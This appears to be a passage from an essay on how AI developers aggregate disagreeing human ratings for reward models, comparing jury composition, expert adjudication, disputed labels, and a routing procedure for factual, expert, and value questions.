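Suppose 20% of group A and 70% of group B would call a comment toxic, and group A supplies 80% of the annotators. Pooling all the ratings gives 30%, so the comment passes a majority vote. A jury with equal numbers from each group gives 45%, and the comment still passes. A jury of 12 with nine members from group B gives 57.5%, and the comment fails. Each group's views are the same in all three cases, so the developer's choice of jury decides the outcome.

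That choice can be reasonable if the comment insults group B and the question is whether its members find it offensive. It is a poor way to decide whether a court case exists, because knowing which group to add more members from requires already knowing the answer. The simulated jurors also can't look anything up. If the system hasn't learned to recognise invented cases, it can't predict that a careful juror would notice one.

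Coyne warns that developers can present their own preferences as the public's judgment, and so appear to share responsibility they have kept. A developer who tries several juries and keeps the one whose verdict suits them would be doing this. Fixing the jury's composition in advance and publishing it, along with the results for other compositions, would make this harder.

### Adjudication and disputed labels

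Unlike these methods, adjudication is meant to establish whether a disputed fact is true. It also has the strongest evidence behind it, from the studies of retinal photographs and mammograms.

An operator seldom has enough experts to review everything, so it matters which items they review. In the audit example, suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 unresolved corrections have strong support from one camp and strong opposition from the other, and 60% of them are right. If the reviewers made no mistakes, reviewing those 2,000 would recover 1,200 correct ones and reduce the suppression rate from 76% to 46%. Reviewing 2,000 chosen at random from the 10,000 would recover about 600 and reduce the rate to 61%.

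Reviewers may mistakenly dismiss a sound warning, as arbitrators in the English screening study sometimes did with warnings from the AI system. The operator should therefore audit some of the reviewers' rejections too. On a public platform, people who distrust the reviewers may also stop trusting the notes, and no study described so far measures that loss of trust.

When review is impossible or too slow, an operator can mark the item as disputed and give the reasons. For example, a chatbot's answer might include the note "A reviewer could not find this case in the court's database", with a link to the search. The note and link help readers check for themselves, which a "disputed" label alone would not.

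There is only indirect evidence about how readers respond when they see that reviewers disagree. People trust notes on X more than bare warnings mainly because notes explain what is wrong. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports that even warnings from partisan sources can correct false beliefs, which suggests that a message doesn't need support from both camps to be useful.

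"Disputed" labels are also easy to abuse. A small group could object to every true statement it dislikes until readers learned to ignore the label or to doubt everything. In the audit example, if the operator showed all the unresolved corrections, readers would see 7,000 wrong ones along with the 3,000 right ones. The operator should require a specific reason for each objection that someone else can check.

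### A routing procedure for AI feedback

An AI developer can use different methods for different ratings. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and handling each in a way that suits it. For example, a single score for a reply about a legal dispute may combine judgments about a citation that someone can look up, a legal argument that needs a lawyer to assess, and a tone that some people find cold.

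The developer first asks whether a record or a test can settle the question and, if not, whether an expert could. If none of these can, the question is one of value, and the developer has to decide whose values should count.

| Question | Rule | Default outcome | Record of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable: does the cited court case exist? | One specific objection triggers a check, and the result of the check decides | The answer stays out of training until someone checks it | The objection, the source consulted and the result |
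| Needs expertise: is this drug dose safe? | Two experts judge separately, then discuss any disagreement; a third decides if they still disagree | The answer stays out of training, and the chatbot tells users that it is uncertain | Each expert's first verdict and reasons |
| Value, community standards: would people find this joke offensive? | A representative sample rates it, and the reward model learns the split | The developer collects more ratings and names no winner | The ratings, broken down by group |
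| Value, public controversy: should the chatbot take a side on abortion? | A representative panel votes under a threshold fixed in advance | The chatbot sets out the main positions without choosing one | The vote and the minority's reasons; outvoted members stay on the panel |
| Value, house style: should the chatbot sound formal? | The developer decides | The existing style guide applies | Disagreements that show where the guide is unclear |

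Raters need different instructions for each branch. For facts, Coyne suggests wording such as "given what you know," and for community standards, a question about what most people would find offensive. For public controversies, the instructions can ask whether the system should be able to produce the output at all.

The first branch departs from Coyne, who uses Condorcet's theorem to defend yes-or-no labels from pooled votes on factual questions. That argument fails when most raters are likely to miss a fault. The table also puts checkable questions first because people may disagree about whether a question is factual. An election's vote count is politically contentious, but anyone can compare a claim about it with the official figures. If a check proves impossible, the developer has lost a little time and can move to the next branch.

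The last step is to ask how much harm each error would do, which can change the default. If p is the chance that an unresolved correction is right, showing it is worthwhile when

p × benefit of a right correction > (1 − p) × harm of a wrong one.

With p at 30%, as in the audit, a right correction must do more than 2.3 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. For contested corrections with a 60% chance of being right, a right one needs to do only about two thirds as much good as a wrong one does harm. A developer might therefore show an unresolved warning about a possible scam, with its reasons, but hold back an unresolved correction to a drug dose and tell users to ask a pharmacist. Developers can use the same comparison to decide how much to spend on checking lone objections.

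AI judges can raise objections in the first two branches, but they can't replace the human raters, since even a minority veto with 14 models missed about two thirds of invalid comments. An open platform also needs some protection against organised voting. Requiring cross-group agreement for publication without review can still provide it, as long as a well-supported item that one camp rejects goes to a reviewer instead of being dropped.

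Researchers have tested some of these steps separately. Checking individual objections, having experts discuss, and averaging ratings (which preserves some of the disagreement) each did better than a majority vote in at least one study. Sorting questions into branches, setting defaults, recording dissent, and using a representative panel for public controversies are proposals. Coyne acknowledges that separate pipelines would need more computing power and that developers would still have to decide how much each quality should count in the final reward.

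A developer could test the whole procedure on one batch of rated answers by training one reward model on majority labels and another on the routed labels, spending the same total on raters and reviewers for each. Experts who had not worked on either set of labels would then judge a random sample of new answers that the two models scored very differently. They should also judge a sample of the answers each branch left unresolved, because a router that sends too many factual questions to a vote will suppress correct ratings, as the old rule did.
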